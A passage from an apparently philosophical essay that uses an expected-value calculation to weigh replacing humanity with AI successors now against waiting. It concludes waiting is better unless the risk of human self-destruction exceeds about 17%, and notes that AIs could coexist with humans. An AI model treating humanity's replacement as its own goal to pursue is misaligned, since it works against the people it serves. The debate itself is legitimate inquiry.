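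Waiting is also risky, because humans might destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases before building any successors, which is also irreversible. If r is the chance that this happens during the wait and leaves nothing of value behind, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 1.16. On these figures, waiting is still better than immediate replacement if r is below about 17%, even if AI successors would face no such dangers. Someone who thinks r is higher has a reason to build AI successors soon. To argue for replacing humanity soon, they would also have to explain why the AIs could not live alongside humans, or wait in reserve in case humans destroyed themselves.
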